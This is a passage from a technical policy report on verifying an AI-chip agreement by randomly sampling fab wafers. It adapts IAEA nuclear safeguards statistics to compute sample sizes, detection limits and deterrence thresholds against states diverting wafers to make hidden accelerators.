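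Estimates of the world total are too uncertain to reveal even the largest of these runs. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed more about its volumes (Epoch AI, *Changelog*).

A violator might also have easier ways to get accelerators than making them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median equals about 264,000 base-case accelerators, or 15,000 wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that roughly a million existing AI chips may have no traceable owner. Until most of those were found, preventing a fab from adding another 1,000 would make little difference. Later, hidden production could become the main source of new unmonitored chips,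 and a small goal quantity would be more useful.

The right goal quantity therefore depends on the agreement. If it prohibits training above 10^24 operations, even 1,000 accelerators are a concern. For a limit of 10^27, the threshold for concern is somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000, depending on how long the violator can run them undetected. Ten thousand a year is a reasonable central case. It is at the bottom of Baker's range, and satellites should have a good chance of spotting a cluster that large if the state put it all in one place and did not disguise it. Inspectors could not expect satellites to spot a cluster of 1,000.

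### One month instead of twelve

A goal quantity also needs a time period. If the fab makes 10,000 hidden accelerators evenly over a year, it diverts about 49 wafers a month, or 0.05% of its wafer starts. If it makes them all in one month, it diverts 585 of that month's 100,000 wafers, or 0.6%. Making a million accelerators in one month would take more than half of that month's production.

Concentrating production in one month makes the diverted wafers easier to find that month, but leaves none to find in the other eleven. If inspectors examine the same percentage of wafers every month, each diverted wafer is equally likely to be sampled no matter when the fab makes it, so neither schedule gives the violator an advantage. If inspectors visit only a few times a year, the violator can fit the whole run between visits, although this is somewhat harder because wafers spend many weeks in the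 fab.

The supply of cover products also limits how fast a run can be. With the product mix expected at 3 nm in 2026, the fab would have only about 40,000 cover wafers a month. The 585 wafers would be 1.5% of those, and a run of a million accelerators would not fit into a single month.

The IAEA sets a separate goal for timing. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a state could use in a bomb almost immediately, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month. Inspectors would have more time to detect diverted accelerators, because a violator still has to package them, install them and train a model. But a violator that diverted just under the goal of 10,000 accelerators a year would have nearly 50,000 after five years, so inspectors would need to keep a running total of what they might have missed.

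## How many wafers must inspectors examine?

If the goal quantity is 10,000 accelerators a year, inspectors are looking for 585 diverted wafers among the 1.2 million the fab starts. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to examine about 6,100 randomly chosen wafers a year, or 17 a day. The number rises to about 59,400 a year for 1,000 hidden accelerators and falls to 60 for a million.

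The published proposals do not calculate sample sizes for wafers. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" to confirm that new chips contain the agreed control mechanisms. A small number may be enough for that purpose, because a flaw in a design normally appears in every chip made from it. But a small sample could miss diverted wafers, because almost every other wafer in the fab matches its records. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when they check thousands of containers of uranium, a few of which might be empty, and their formulas work for fabs too.

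### The chance of missing every diverted wafer

Let N be the number of wafers on the sampling list, M the number of diverted wafers among them, and n the number that inspectors examine. Inspectors never draw the same wafer twice. They could draw C(N, n) different samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Of those samples, C(N − M, n) contain no diverted wafers. If every sample is equally likely, then

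chance of a miss = C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

Both numbers are enormous in a real fab, but most of their factors cancel. The first diverted wafer has a chance of (N − n)/N of staying out of the sample. If it does, the second has a chance of (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all M diverted wafers. The chance of a miss is the product of these M fractions.

In the earlier example, with 1,000 wafers, 10 of them diverted and 100 examined, the product is 34.7%. The simpler calculation, 0.9^10, gives 34.9%, which is slightly too high because it treats all ten fractions as equal to the first, when each is a little smaller than the one before. The difference almost disappears for a long list with few diverted wafers, so the chance of a miss is then very nearly (1 − n/N)^M.

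Inspectors choose the chance of a miss that they are willing to accept, usually written β, and solve for the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/M)), rounded up

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives this as the agency's basic formula. In the nuclear version, M is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain the goal amount. An IAEA technical manual (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. If the goal amount is 1,500 kg, the state has to empty 75 containers, and inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a miss must check 470.

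The formula is accurate enough for practical purposes. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact sample size was the same as the formula's or up to three items smaller in every case relevant to safeguards. The 1982 manual also gives a closer approximation, n = ½(1 − β^(1/M))(2N − M + 1), which matches the exact calculation for all the base-case quantities below.

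Some approximations give too small a sample. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) examined two methods that Sandia National Laboratories used to decide how many nuclear weapons to test. One of them in effect assumed one more defective weapon than there was. For a stockpile of 100 with five defective, it called for 32 tests when 90% confidence required 37. The discrepancy vanished for stockpiles of a few thousand weapons, because one more defective weapon makes no difference when 5% of the stockpile is already a large number.

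An even simpler formula is good enough for mental arithmetic. When M is more than a few dozen, 1 − β^(1/M) is close to ln(1/β)/M, so

n ≈ (N/M) × ln(1/β)

The logarithm is about 2.3 for a 90% chance of detection, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%. A sample of n wafers contains nM/N diverted ones on average, and the logarithm is how large that average must be. For a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted wafer, inspectors need a sample that would contain three on average. Some samples of that size will contain five or six, and about one in twenty will contain none.

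The 1982 manual derives the same shortcut from game theory. In its model, a violator falsifies whichever items minimise the chance of detection, and an inspector picks sample sizes to maximise that minimum. The resulting sample sizes are almost the same as those from the basic formula.

### How high should the detection probability be?

IAEA experts use detection probability as their main measure of effectiveness when they verify nuclear material, according to Bevill, Krieger and colleagues in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*. The paper defines it much as this report does, as the chance of identifying at least one falsified item if a state has diverted one significant quantity.

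There is no single required detection probability. The three common levels in the IAEA glossary are 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high). The US Department of Energy is stricter with its own stocks. *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* sets out the rules that Los Alamos National Laboratory follows. If a sample contains no defects, the laboratory must be able to state with 95% confidence that no more than 3% of its most sensitive items are defective. For less sensitive categories the limit is 5% or 10%.

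Proposals for AI chips use similar values. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives a formula for inspecting finished chips, with a table of sample sizes for a 90% chance of detection. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald aims for a 95% chance of noticing within six months that a given exported chip has gone missing.

Even a 20% chance of detection can be useful, because the IAEA's stated aim includes deterring states through the risk of early detection, and a state that keeps diverting material takes that risk repeatedly. Five independent inspections at 20% each give a 67% chance of detection. Whether 20% would deter a government that badly wanted a secret AI project is a political judgement.

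For 10,000 hidden accelerators in the base case, the formula gives a sample of 458 wafers a year for a 20% chance of detection, 1,421 for 50% and 4,713 for 90%. Halving the chance of a miss adds about 1,400 wafers, whether it falls from 100% to 50% or from 10% to 5%. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% therefore doubles the sample, and going from 99% to 99.9% would add the same number again. Certainty is impractical because inspectors would have to examine all but 584 of the year's wafers to be sure of finding one of the 585 with hidden accelerators.

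The calculations below use a 95% detection probability unless otherwise noted. This is above the IAEA's "high" level, matches the American rule, and requires inspectors to examine 30% more wafers than a 90% probability would.

### The base case, line by line

The full calculation for 10,000 hidden accelerators at 95% is short:

1. Each diverted wafer yields 17.1 accelerators, and 10,000 ÷ 17.1 = 584.8, so M = 585.
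2. The accepted chance of a miss is β = 0.05.
3. The chance that any one diverted wafer stays out of the sample can be at most 0.05^(1/585) = 0.9948922.
4. The sampling fraction, meaning the share of listed wafers that inspectors examine, is therefore 1 − 0.9948922 = 0.0051078, or about 0.51%.
5. The sample is 1,200,000 × 0.0051078 = 6,129.4, which rounds up to 6,130 wafers.

The exact calculation gives 6,128 wafers, and the shortcut gives 6,145. Each diverted wafer has a 99.5% chance of staying out of the sample, but the violator needs all 585 to stay out, and the chance of that is only 5%.

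The same steps give the yearly sample for each quantity in the exact calculation:

| Hidden accelerators a year | Diverted wafers | Sample for 90% | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% | Sampling fraction at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 45,930 | 59,408 | 90,101 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 585 | 4,713 | 6,128 | 9,408 | 0.51% |
| 100,000 | 5,848 | 472 | 614 | 943 | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 58,480 | 47 | 60 | 93 | 0.005% |

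The IAEA formula gives answers one or two wafers higher in all twelve cases, in line with what Krieger and Burr found. The last digits matter little because the estimate of 17.1 accelerators per wafer could easily be off by a quarter.

Each tenfold cut in the goal quantity multiplies the sample by about ten. To find a run of a million accelerators, inspectors would need to examine about five wafers a month, which one inspector could do in about a day if each wafer took an hour. A run of 100,000 would require about 12 wafers a week. A run of 1,000 would require 163 wafers every day of the year, or one in twenty of the wafers the fab makes. An agreement with a limit as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose would need a sample close to this size, and inspectors might then prefer to check every wafer automatically.

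### When the size of the fab matters

In statistical tables for quality control, the required sample levels off as the population grows, which can give the impression that the size of the fab is irrelevant. Wendelberger calculated that 99 samples are enough to rule out a defect rate of 3% with 95% confidence, whether a store holds 15,000 items or 10 million. For defect rates of 5% and 10%, the required samples stay at 59 and 29 over the same range. Darby's figures level off even sooner. To show with 90% confidence that no more than a tenth of a stockpile is defective, engineers must test 9 weapons in a stockpile of 10, but only 22 in a stockpile of 532 or more.

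In the base case, the number of wafers inspectors must examine to detect a fixed number of hidden accelerators grows in proportion to the fab's output. If ten fabs of the same size together hid 10,000 accelerators, 585 of their 12 million wafers would be diverted, and inspectors would need to examine about 61,300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they examined only 6,128, the chance would fall to 26%.

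Both results follow from the shortcut, in which the sample depends only on the ratio N/M. The quality-control tables assume a fixed share of bad items, so a bigger store contains proportionally more of them and the ratio stays the same. For an AI agreement, the important quantity is the number of accelerators a violator gets, which doesn't depend on the size of the fab. A bigger fab therefore gives the violator more honest wafers to hide among.

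Shavit's sample sizes for finished AI chips follow the second pattern. About 82 H100s could have trained Google's PaLM in a year. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates that catching a run of that size with 90% probability would require 29 chip inspections a year for an owner of 1,000 chips, 2,980 for an owner of 100,000 and 299,000 for an owner of 10 million. In each case, inspectors check about 3% of the owner's chips.

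These figures are also an independent check on the shortcut. For 100,000 chips, about 81 of them in the forbidden run (the table rounds 81.1 up to 82), the shortcut gives about 2,840 inspections. Shavit's figure of 2,980 is 5% higher because each chip saves evidence of its activity only at random moments, and about one chip in twenty would save none during the 30 days the calculation allows for detection.

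The sampling fraction is therefore a better guide for negotiators than the sample size. For a goal quantity of 10,000 accelerators, inspectors need to examine about 0.51% of the listed wafers, whether the list covers one building or a whole company. A treaty that fixed the number of wafers instead would favour countries with large fabs, because inspectors would be less likely to examine any given diverted wafer there.

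### Splitting the diversion

If inspectors examine the same fraction of every group of wafers, it doesn't help a violator to split up the diverted wafers so that each group contains less than the goal quantity. The violator could divert a few wafers in each of several fabs, or record some as phone processors and others as laptop chips. Each diverted wafer would still have the same chance of escaping detection, and the violator would still need all of them to escape.

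The 1982 manual demonstrates this with a fuel plant whose material falls into seven groups. The inspectors choose a sample in each group that would miss a theft of the full 1,500 kg from that group at most 5% of the time. In the manual's example, a thief instead takes 600 kg from each of the two largest groups and the remaining 300 kg from three others. The inspectors then have about a 30% chance of missing the theft in each of the two largest groups and a 74% to 85% chance in each of the other three. Multiplying these chances together gives the thief only a 4.4% chance of escaping detection in all five groups.

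This simple multiplication works only if inspectors recognise every falsified item they examine. Bevill and colleagues studied the harder case, in which instruments have measurement errors and a state can take a little from many containers or a lot from a few. No simple formula gives the state's best split in that case, so they had to search for it by computer. In their made-up example of a uranium enrichment plant, the state did best by taking about a fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium, which left inspectors with an 11% chance of catching it.

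The rule for equal fractions matters for countries that make chips in several places. If only one of ten fabs accepts inspectors, a perfect sample there provides no information about the other nine. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* makes a similar point about companies that pool small shares of their chips for one forbidden training run, and suggests treating them as a single owner with one large stock.

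### Catching a run early

Inspectors working through a yearly sample may not find a diverted wafer until late in the year. Suppose the operator diverts about 487 wafers every month to make 100,000 hidden accelerators in a year, and inspectors spread their 614 samples evenly over the same period, examining about 51 wafers a month. The chance that they have found at least one diverted wafer is 22% after one month, 53% after three, 78% after six and 95% by the end of the year.

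If 487 of a month's 100,000 wafers were diverted, inspectors would need to examine 612 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that month. This is almost the same as the 614 needed for the whole year, because the share of diverted wafers is the same in both and only the share matters when the list is this long. Sampling every month would bring the year's total to about 7,300 wafers.

With the extra work of monthly detection, a violator caught on schedule has made about 8,300 accelerators instead of 100,000, so requiring faster detection amounts to setting a lower goal quantity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends this approach. Inspectors who want to stop a forbidden training run before it finishes can set their threshold at a fraction of the full run and sample continuously.

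To make 10,000 accelerators a year, the operator would divert about 49 wafers a month. Inspectors would have to examine about 5,900 wafers a month, or 71,000 a year, to find a diverted one within a month. That is more than they would need to examine to detect production of 1,000 accelerators a year.

Inspectors who spread the ordinary yearly sample evenly examine 511 wafers a month. If the operator rushes all 585 diverted wafers through the fab in a single month, that month's sample gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, so they can detect the diversion early without examining any extra wafers.

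How quickly inspectors need an answer depends on how long it takes to package and install the dies after they leave the fab. If that takes several months, waiting three or four months for a likely detection may be acceptable, and the number of wafers inspectors must examine falls in proportion. Detection within any quarter takes about four times the yearly sample, compared with twelve times for detection within any month.

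### Wafers, lots or dies

Inspectors looking for a swap would do much better to sample whole wafers than cut dies, although Scher and Thiergart write about sampling chips, as do Wasil and colleagues.

A wafer holds about 613 phone processors of 100 mm² but only 60 accelerator dies, so accelerators are harder to find by random sampling once the wafers are cut. If the operator diverts 5,848 wafers to make 100,000 accelerators, 0.49% of the year's wafers are diverted. After all the year's wafers are cut, about 351,000 of the 732 million dies, or 0.048%, are accelerator dies. Inspectors drawing dies at random would need about 6,250 for a 95% chance of finding at least one accelerator die, about ten times the 614 wafers they would have needed before cutting.

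The sample rises to about 9,400 dies if inspectors draw it after the fab has discarded the faulty ones, because an honest wafer then still contributes about 550 dies and a diverted one only 36. Inspectors could avoid needing a larger sample if every die carried an identifier that tied it to its wafer. They could then pick a wafer from the records and ask to see one of its dies. If that wafer had been diverted, the operator would have no phone die with the right identifier to show them.

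Checking larger units can save work when one inspection can verify everything inside. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month would be enough to monitor a million exported AI chips. That is about 420 inspections in six months, so each would have to cover more than 2,000 chips on average. This is plausible because an auditor at a data centre can count the servers and open only a few.

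A lot of 25 wafers is such a unit if the whole lot carries the same product, because inspectors can then identify all 25 by examining one. The IAEA uses two-stage sampling in a related situation, where items sit inside containers, such as fuel assemblies in baskets. In the base case, the fab processes 48,000 full lots a year, and 5,848 diverted wafers fill 234 of them. Inspectors who examine one wafer from each of 610 randomly chosen lots have a 95% chance of finding a diverted wafer. Examining all 25 wafers in each of those lots would bring the total to 15,250 without improving that chance.

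| Hidden accelerators a year | Diverted lots | Wafers needed if drawn individually | Lots needed, with one wafer from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 59,408 | 30,317 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 6,128 | 5,632 |
| 100,000 | 234 | 614 | 610 |
| 1 million | 2,340 | 60 | 60 |

For large diversions the two methods hardly differ, because a few hundred wafers drawn at random from 48,000 lots nearly all come from different lots. The saving grows with the sample size. When inspectors draw 59,408 individual wafers, many come from lots they have already checked, and checking those lots again adds no information. Rounding also helps inspectors in the top row, because 59 wafers would fill two lots and part of a third, so an operator that diverts only whole lots has to divert 75.

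The saving disappears if the operator can mix products within a lot. If the operator hides one accelerator wafer in each of 59 phone lots, taking one wafer from each of 30,317 lots gives only a 78% chance of picking at least one of those 59 wafers. For the corresponding sample for 10,000 accelerators, mixing lowers the chance only from 95% to 94%. Mixing would be awkward for the operator, because the lithography machines would have to change masks partway through the lot for layer after layer, and instruments on the machines could log each change. For a small goal quantity, inspectors should still use the larger sample unless they have such logs and trust them.

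Opening a few carriers and checking every wafer inside has the opposite weakness. Checking 24 carriers, or 600 wafers, would be enough to detect the diversion of 5,848 wafers if each were in a different lot. If the operator diverted whole lots instead, the same check would have only an 11% chance of detecting it. The operator can choose its method after learning how the inspectors work, so the inspectors should spread their sample over as many lots as possible.

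### What the calculation assumes

Every figure above assumes that the sampling list is complete. A wafer that isn't on the list can't be selected, however large the sample, and a fab could have several ways to keep wafers off the list.

The operator must also be unable to predict which wafers inspectors will choose. The IAEA glossary distinguishes random sampling, in which every item has an equal chance of selection, from systematic sampling, in which inspectors take items at a fixed interval. To examine the base case's 6,128 wafers a year by systematic sampling, inspectors would take roughly every 196th wafer. An operator that learned where the count began could put all its diverted wafers between the sampled ones.

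Secrecy is not enough if the operator can rewrite the records after the draw. To prevent this at fuel plants, operators submit production data to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates. A fab could similarly make a binding declaration of the product on each wafer before it knows which wafers the inspectors will choose. The inspectors would have to see those wafers soon after the draw, before anyone could replace a diverted wafer with a real phone wafer.

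The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every accelerator wafer they examine. The IAEA separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of identifying it as false, and detection requires both steps. The sample sizes above account only for the chance of selection, so inspectors who sometimes fail to recognise an accelerator wafer need to examine more wafers.

Partial falsification, which complicates nuclear inspections, should matter less in a fab. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* tested the usual assumption that a state takes the same amount from every item it falsifies, and its results suggested that it is complicated to determine how effective measurements are for partly emptied items. A fab operator could do something similar by printing six accelerator dies on each wafer and filling the rest with phone processors.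 But it would then need ten times as many wafers, and each would still have six conspicuously large dies. As long as inspectors look at the whole wafer, an operator hiding accelerators would do better to fill each wafer with them.

Wafers also differ in how many working accelerators they yield. The IAEA formula similarly ignores variation, treating all containers in a group as equally full. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers a state that empties as few containers as possible when their contents vary, which makes the number of falsified containers uncertain. A fab operator is less able to exploit such variation, because it cannot know which wafers will yield well until it has made them, and differences in yield largely average out across 585 wafers.

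A wrong estimate of the average yield matters more. At a usable-die yield of 85%, 10,000 accelerators would take only about 410 wafers, and a sample of 6,128 wafers would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of those 410.

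## How many accelerators could still slip through?

Suppose inspectors examine 600 random wafers a month, slightly more than the 511 they need for a goal of 10,000 accelerators a year, and every wafer matches its record. They could still have missed some diverted wafers, but the clean sample limits how many they could plausibly have missed. After one clean month, the limit is about 500 wafers, or 8,500 accelerators. After twelve clean months, the limit for the whole year is also about 500 wafers.

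### The rule of three

The limit is the diverted share p at which a sample of n wafers would have a 5% chance of being clean. It follows from the shortcut for sample sizes, n ≈ (N/M) × ln(1/β), because M/N is the diverted share and the logarithm is about 3 for 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it became well known in medicine through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Another paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a record with no complications as proof that an operation is safe. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is below about 3%.

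For 600 clean wafers the rule gives 0.5%, which is 500 of the 100,000 wafers the fab starts in a month. The IAEA's 1982 manual has a slightly more accurate formula, which is its sample-size formula with the sample and the number of false items swapped:

U = ½(1 − β^(1/n))(2N − n + 1)

U is the largest number of false items consistent with a clean sample, and β is again 0.05. In the base case, U is 497 wafers, enough for about 8,500 accelerators.

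In the manual's example, inspectors check 48 of 360 containers and find nothing wrong. Up to 21 of the other 312 could still be false. The rule of three would give 22.5, which is slightly more cautious. If two of the 48 had been false, the limit would have risen to 44, including those two. Fab inspectors are unlikely to need that second calculation, because finding a single diverted wafer would already have started a search.

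The limit applies to the whole list from which inspectors drew the sample, but any false items must be among those they did not examine, so the share of false items could be higher there. Darby notes that this matters for small stockpiles. If engineers test 37 of 100 weapons and all 37 pass, they can be 90% confident that no more than five of the 100 are defective, but five would be nearly 8% of the 63 they did not test. In a fab, the difference is too small to matter because inspectors sample only 0.6% of the list.

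### What the 95% means

The 95% is how often the method works. If the operator had diverted 497 wafers, one random sample in 20 would be clean, and the inspectors would then set a limit no higher than the true number. Clean samples would be rarer if it had diverted more. Decision Science News illustrates this with simulated data in which the true defect rate is 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.3%. A correct method should put its upper limit above the true rate about 95% of the time.

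Zero diverted wafers is the best fit to a clean sample, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 497-wafer limit that the operator probably diverted about 500. It would be a lesser mistake, but still a mistake, to read the result as a 95% chance that the operator diverted fewer than 497. The limit also depends on how much confidence the inspectors want. The same 600 clean wafers give a limit of about 115 diverted wafers at 50% confidence and 760 at 99%.

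### Twelve clean months

Over a year, inspectors examine 7,200 of the fab's 1.2 million wafers. The rule of three limits the diverted share to 3/7,200, or 0.042%, which again comes to 500 wafers. This limit is twelve times smaller because the sample is twelve times larger, but it applies to twelve times as many wafers.

Each monthly limit of 497 wafers is correct for its own month, but adding up twelve of them greatly overstates how many wafers could escape in a year. The total, 5,964 wafers or about 102,000 accelerators, assumes that the operator escapes detection every month. An operator diverting 497 wafers a month has only a 5% chance of getting through each month, a 1 in 400 chance of getting through two, and about a 1 in 4 quadrillion chance of getting through all twelve.

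Inspectors should therefore calculate one limit for the whole period. After five clean years at the same sampling fraction, that limit is still only about 500 wafers in total. An operator that stayed just under a goal of 10,000 accelerators a year would need to get about 2,900 wafers past the inspectors in that time, and would have about a 1 in 44 million chance of succeeding.

The running limit is valid only if inspectors sample every month at the same rate. If the fab shut them out for one month and shipped everything it made that month, clean results from the other eleven months would provide no information about those wafers.

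### What patience gains a violator

The IAEA distinguishes protracted diversion, in which a state removes nuclear material in many small amounts, from abrupt diversion, in which it takes a significant quantity at once. In an early-1980s account of its safeguards, the IAEA considered protracted diversion more likely. A state might take a little at a time over several years, at low risk, to build a secret stockpile for an emergency.

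Diverting wafers slowly doesn't help evade detection if inspectors examine a constant fraction f of the wafers, because each diverted wafer has the same chance of being selected. The chance that the first k diverted wafers escape and the next is found is (1 − f)^k × f. On average, 1/f wafers are diverted by the time the first is found, including that one.

If inspectors check 600 wafers a month, f is 0.6%, and the first diverted wafer they catch is, on average, the 167th. The 166 that escape are enough for about 2,800 accelerators. The rate of diversion affects only how long this takes. An operator diverting 49 wafers a month, enough for 10,000 accelerators a year, would reach the 167th in three to four months. At ten a month, it would take nearly 17 months.

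Inspectors would catch half of violators by the 116th wafer, which is sooner than the average, but 5% would get about 500 wafers through. An operator that has already diverted 300 wafers without being caught is no safer than when it started, because its next wafer is just as likely to be selected.

| Sampling fraction | Wafers examined a month | Average wafers diverted by the first find | Average accelerators that escape | Wafers at which the chance of escape falls to 5% | Accelerators from those wafers |
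|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 2,995 | 51,000 |
| 0.6% | 600 | 167 | 2,800 | 498 | 8,500 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1,700 | 299 | 5,100 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 20 | 320 | 59 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 150 | 29 | 500 |

The 95% limit is about three times the average in every row. An agreement could keep the average below 1,000 accelerators with a sampling fraction of about 1.7%, but keeping the 95% limit at 1,000 requires a fraction of 5%.

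These averages assume that inspectors examine each selected wafer promptly. If results take a month, the operator keeps whatever it ships in the meantime. An operator that rushed 585 wafers through the fab and shipped them could have the dies for all 10,000 accelerators before inspectors found out. Inspectors would then have to look for the dies outside the fab.

### From a limit to a belief

A government deciding how to respond to a clean year wants to know how likely it is that the fab is cheating. To estimate this, it needs both the sample results and a prior probability, meaning how likely it thought cheating was before the inspection.

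Suppose 100 out of 1,000 fabs each divert 498 wafers a year, and the other 900 are honest. If inspectors sample 0.6% of wafers, about five of the cheating fabs would have a clean record for the year, along with all 900 honest ones. Cheating fabs would therefore make up about 0.6% of those with clean records. If 900 of the 1,000 fabs were cheating instead, about 45 of them would have clean records, along with the 100 honest fabs, so about 31% of the fabs with clean records would be cheating.

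| Probability of cheating before the inspection | After a clean year, if the suspected run is 498 wafers | After a clean year, if the suspected run is 59 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 50% | 5% | 41% |
| 90% | 31% | 86% |

The last column is for a run of 1,000 accelerators, which has a 70% chance of escaping a sample of this size. If inspectors find nothing in a year, that is little evidence against a run that small.

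Choosing a supposedly neutral prior does not avoid the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compared several priors meant to assume as little as possible and found that they gave very different results after a clean sample. One treats every possible share of diverted wafers as equally likely. After 600 clean wafers, it gives a limit of about 500 diverted wafers, almost the same as the rule of three. Another common prior puts more weight on shares near zero and 100%, and gives a limit of about 320. The first prior is also absurd for a fab, since it implies a 50% chance, before any inspection, that the operator is diverting more than half its wafers.

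Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate in further calculations, because it can make a danger look smaller. In their example, one author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%.

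A government could make a similar mistake if, out of caution, it treated the limit of 8,500 accelerators as its estimate of a rival's secret stockpile. It might then start a secret programme of its own in response to accelerators that probably do not exist.

### When is a 50% chance of detection enough?

Inspectors who wanted only a 50% chance of detecting 10,000 accelerators a year would need to examine about 1,400 wafers a year instead of 6,100. Whether a 50% chance of detection would deter a violator depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

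Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple condition. A state that complies gets zero, one that cheats undetected gains d, and one that inspectors catch loses b. If the chance of a miss is β, cheating is worth dβ − b(1 − β) on average. The state should therefore comply when

β < 1/(1 + d/b)

If the penalty equals the gain, inspectors need a detection probability above 50%. If the penalty is three times the gain, they need more than 25%, but if the gain is nine times the penalty, they need more than 90%.

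Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If the fine is 20 times the fare, checking one passenger in 20 makes dodging the fare no cheaper than paying it. Munich's fares, fines and checks roughly fitted the formula, yet the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. A fab operator that could predict which wafers inspectors would choose would have the same advantage.

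A fab operator can also decide how many wafers to divert. Suppose it keeps diverting until inspectors find a diverted wafer, keeps the accelerators it has already made, and is penalized once. If every accelerator is worth the same to it, it benefits from cheating only when the accelerators it keeps are worth more, on average, than avoiding the penalty. It would keep an average of about 2,800 accelerators if inspectors examined 600 wafers a month, and about 14,400 under the 50% plan.

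By this measure, even the weaker plan looks adequate if only money matters. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, computing power equal to 14,400 base-case accelerators would cost about $1.1 billion, while halting the fab for a month would cost it $2 billion in sales at $20,000 a wafer. But a state can value secret accelerators far above their market price, especially if it thinks they could give it a decisive lead in AI.

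*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this kind of race between two countries. Either can advance in secret, and the other has a limited time to find out before the cheater benefits from its head start. In the model, if that time is 12 months, about a 32% chance of detection within it is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. In the base-case fab, inspectors could have a 32% chance of detecting hidden production of 10,000 accelerators a year by examining about 790 wafers annually.

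A higher detection probability can also make an agreement harder to reach. In the same model, each country pays for monitoring and joins only if cooperating is still better than racing after that cost. Monitoring that detects cheating faster may therefore deter it better, but may also cost so much that a country chooses not to join.

Another argument for a lower probability is that a state may care a great deal about appearing to comply. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still look innocent. Even a moderate chance of exposure could deter such a state.

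However, these levels of detection provide little protection if deterrence fails. At the 32% threshold in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, and inspectors take about 31 months on average to find anything. To reduce the success rate to 5%, they would need to average nearly eight times as many findings a month. A government that thinks a single secret project could be catastrophic would want the higher detection rate, even if the lower one would deter a country that behaved as the model assumes.

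The penalty is also uncertain. According to the IAEA's account of its safeguards, governments are very reluctant to say in advance how they would punish a breach, and collective sanctions against Italy in 1936 and Southern Rhodesia in 1968 were not very effective. Inspectors cannot know how a state judges the penalty or the risk of detection. If the state expects only a diplomatic protest, b is small and a 50% chance of detection will not deter it.

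Late detection can weaken the penalty further. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies inspections with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For hidden accelerators, that time might end when the violator finishes training a model, because seizing the chips would no longer take away the model. A 50% chance of detection over a year is much less useful if the violator needs only six months to finish training.

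Inspectors can deter cheating more effectively if they announce the sampling fraction in advance and stick to it, but keep secret which wafers they will check. Avenhaus shows why this commitment matters when false alarms are possible and harm both sides. If inspectors were certain a state was complying, they would prefer not to inspect, and the state would then have a reason to cheat. If inspectors always verify and credibly announce how strict they will be, complying can be the state's best response. False alarms should be rare for accelerator wafers, but inspectors might still be tempted to skip expensive checks after several clean years.

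Inspections also have to reassure the other parties. The IAEA considered this the chief value of its safeguards, with deterrence second, and aimed for a detection probability of 90 to 95%. If a rival government thinks there is a 10% chance that the fab is hiding 10,000 accelerators, a year in which inspectors find nothing would lower that to about 5% under the 50% plan and about 0.6% under a 95% plan. The rival could start with less suspicion if it believed the penalty would deter cheating, but it would then have to trust that the operator's government took the penalty equally seriously.

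## What can each inspection detect, and what would it cost?

Every sample size so far assumes that inspectors recognise an accelerator wafer when they examine one. They should nearly always recognise a simple swap, because a photograph of the whole wafer can distinguish 60 large dies from 600 small ones. Slower tests show more of the circuit but expose more of the chip designer's secrets, and the most thorough one destroys the die. The cheapest plan is to photograph every wafer in the sample and use the slower tests only on wafers that look wrong. Inspecting 600 wafers a month this way would take four to seven inspectors, and the fab would lose almost no silicon.

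### Counting the dies

The base-case accelerator die covers 814 mm², or roughly 26 by 31 mm, while a 100 mm² phone processor is about 10 mm on each side. In a photograph 3,000 pixels wide, each phone die would be about 100 pixels across and each accelerator die at least 260. Narrow lanes left clear for the saw separate the dies. An inspector counting the dies could be off by several dozen without mistaking one product for the other.

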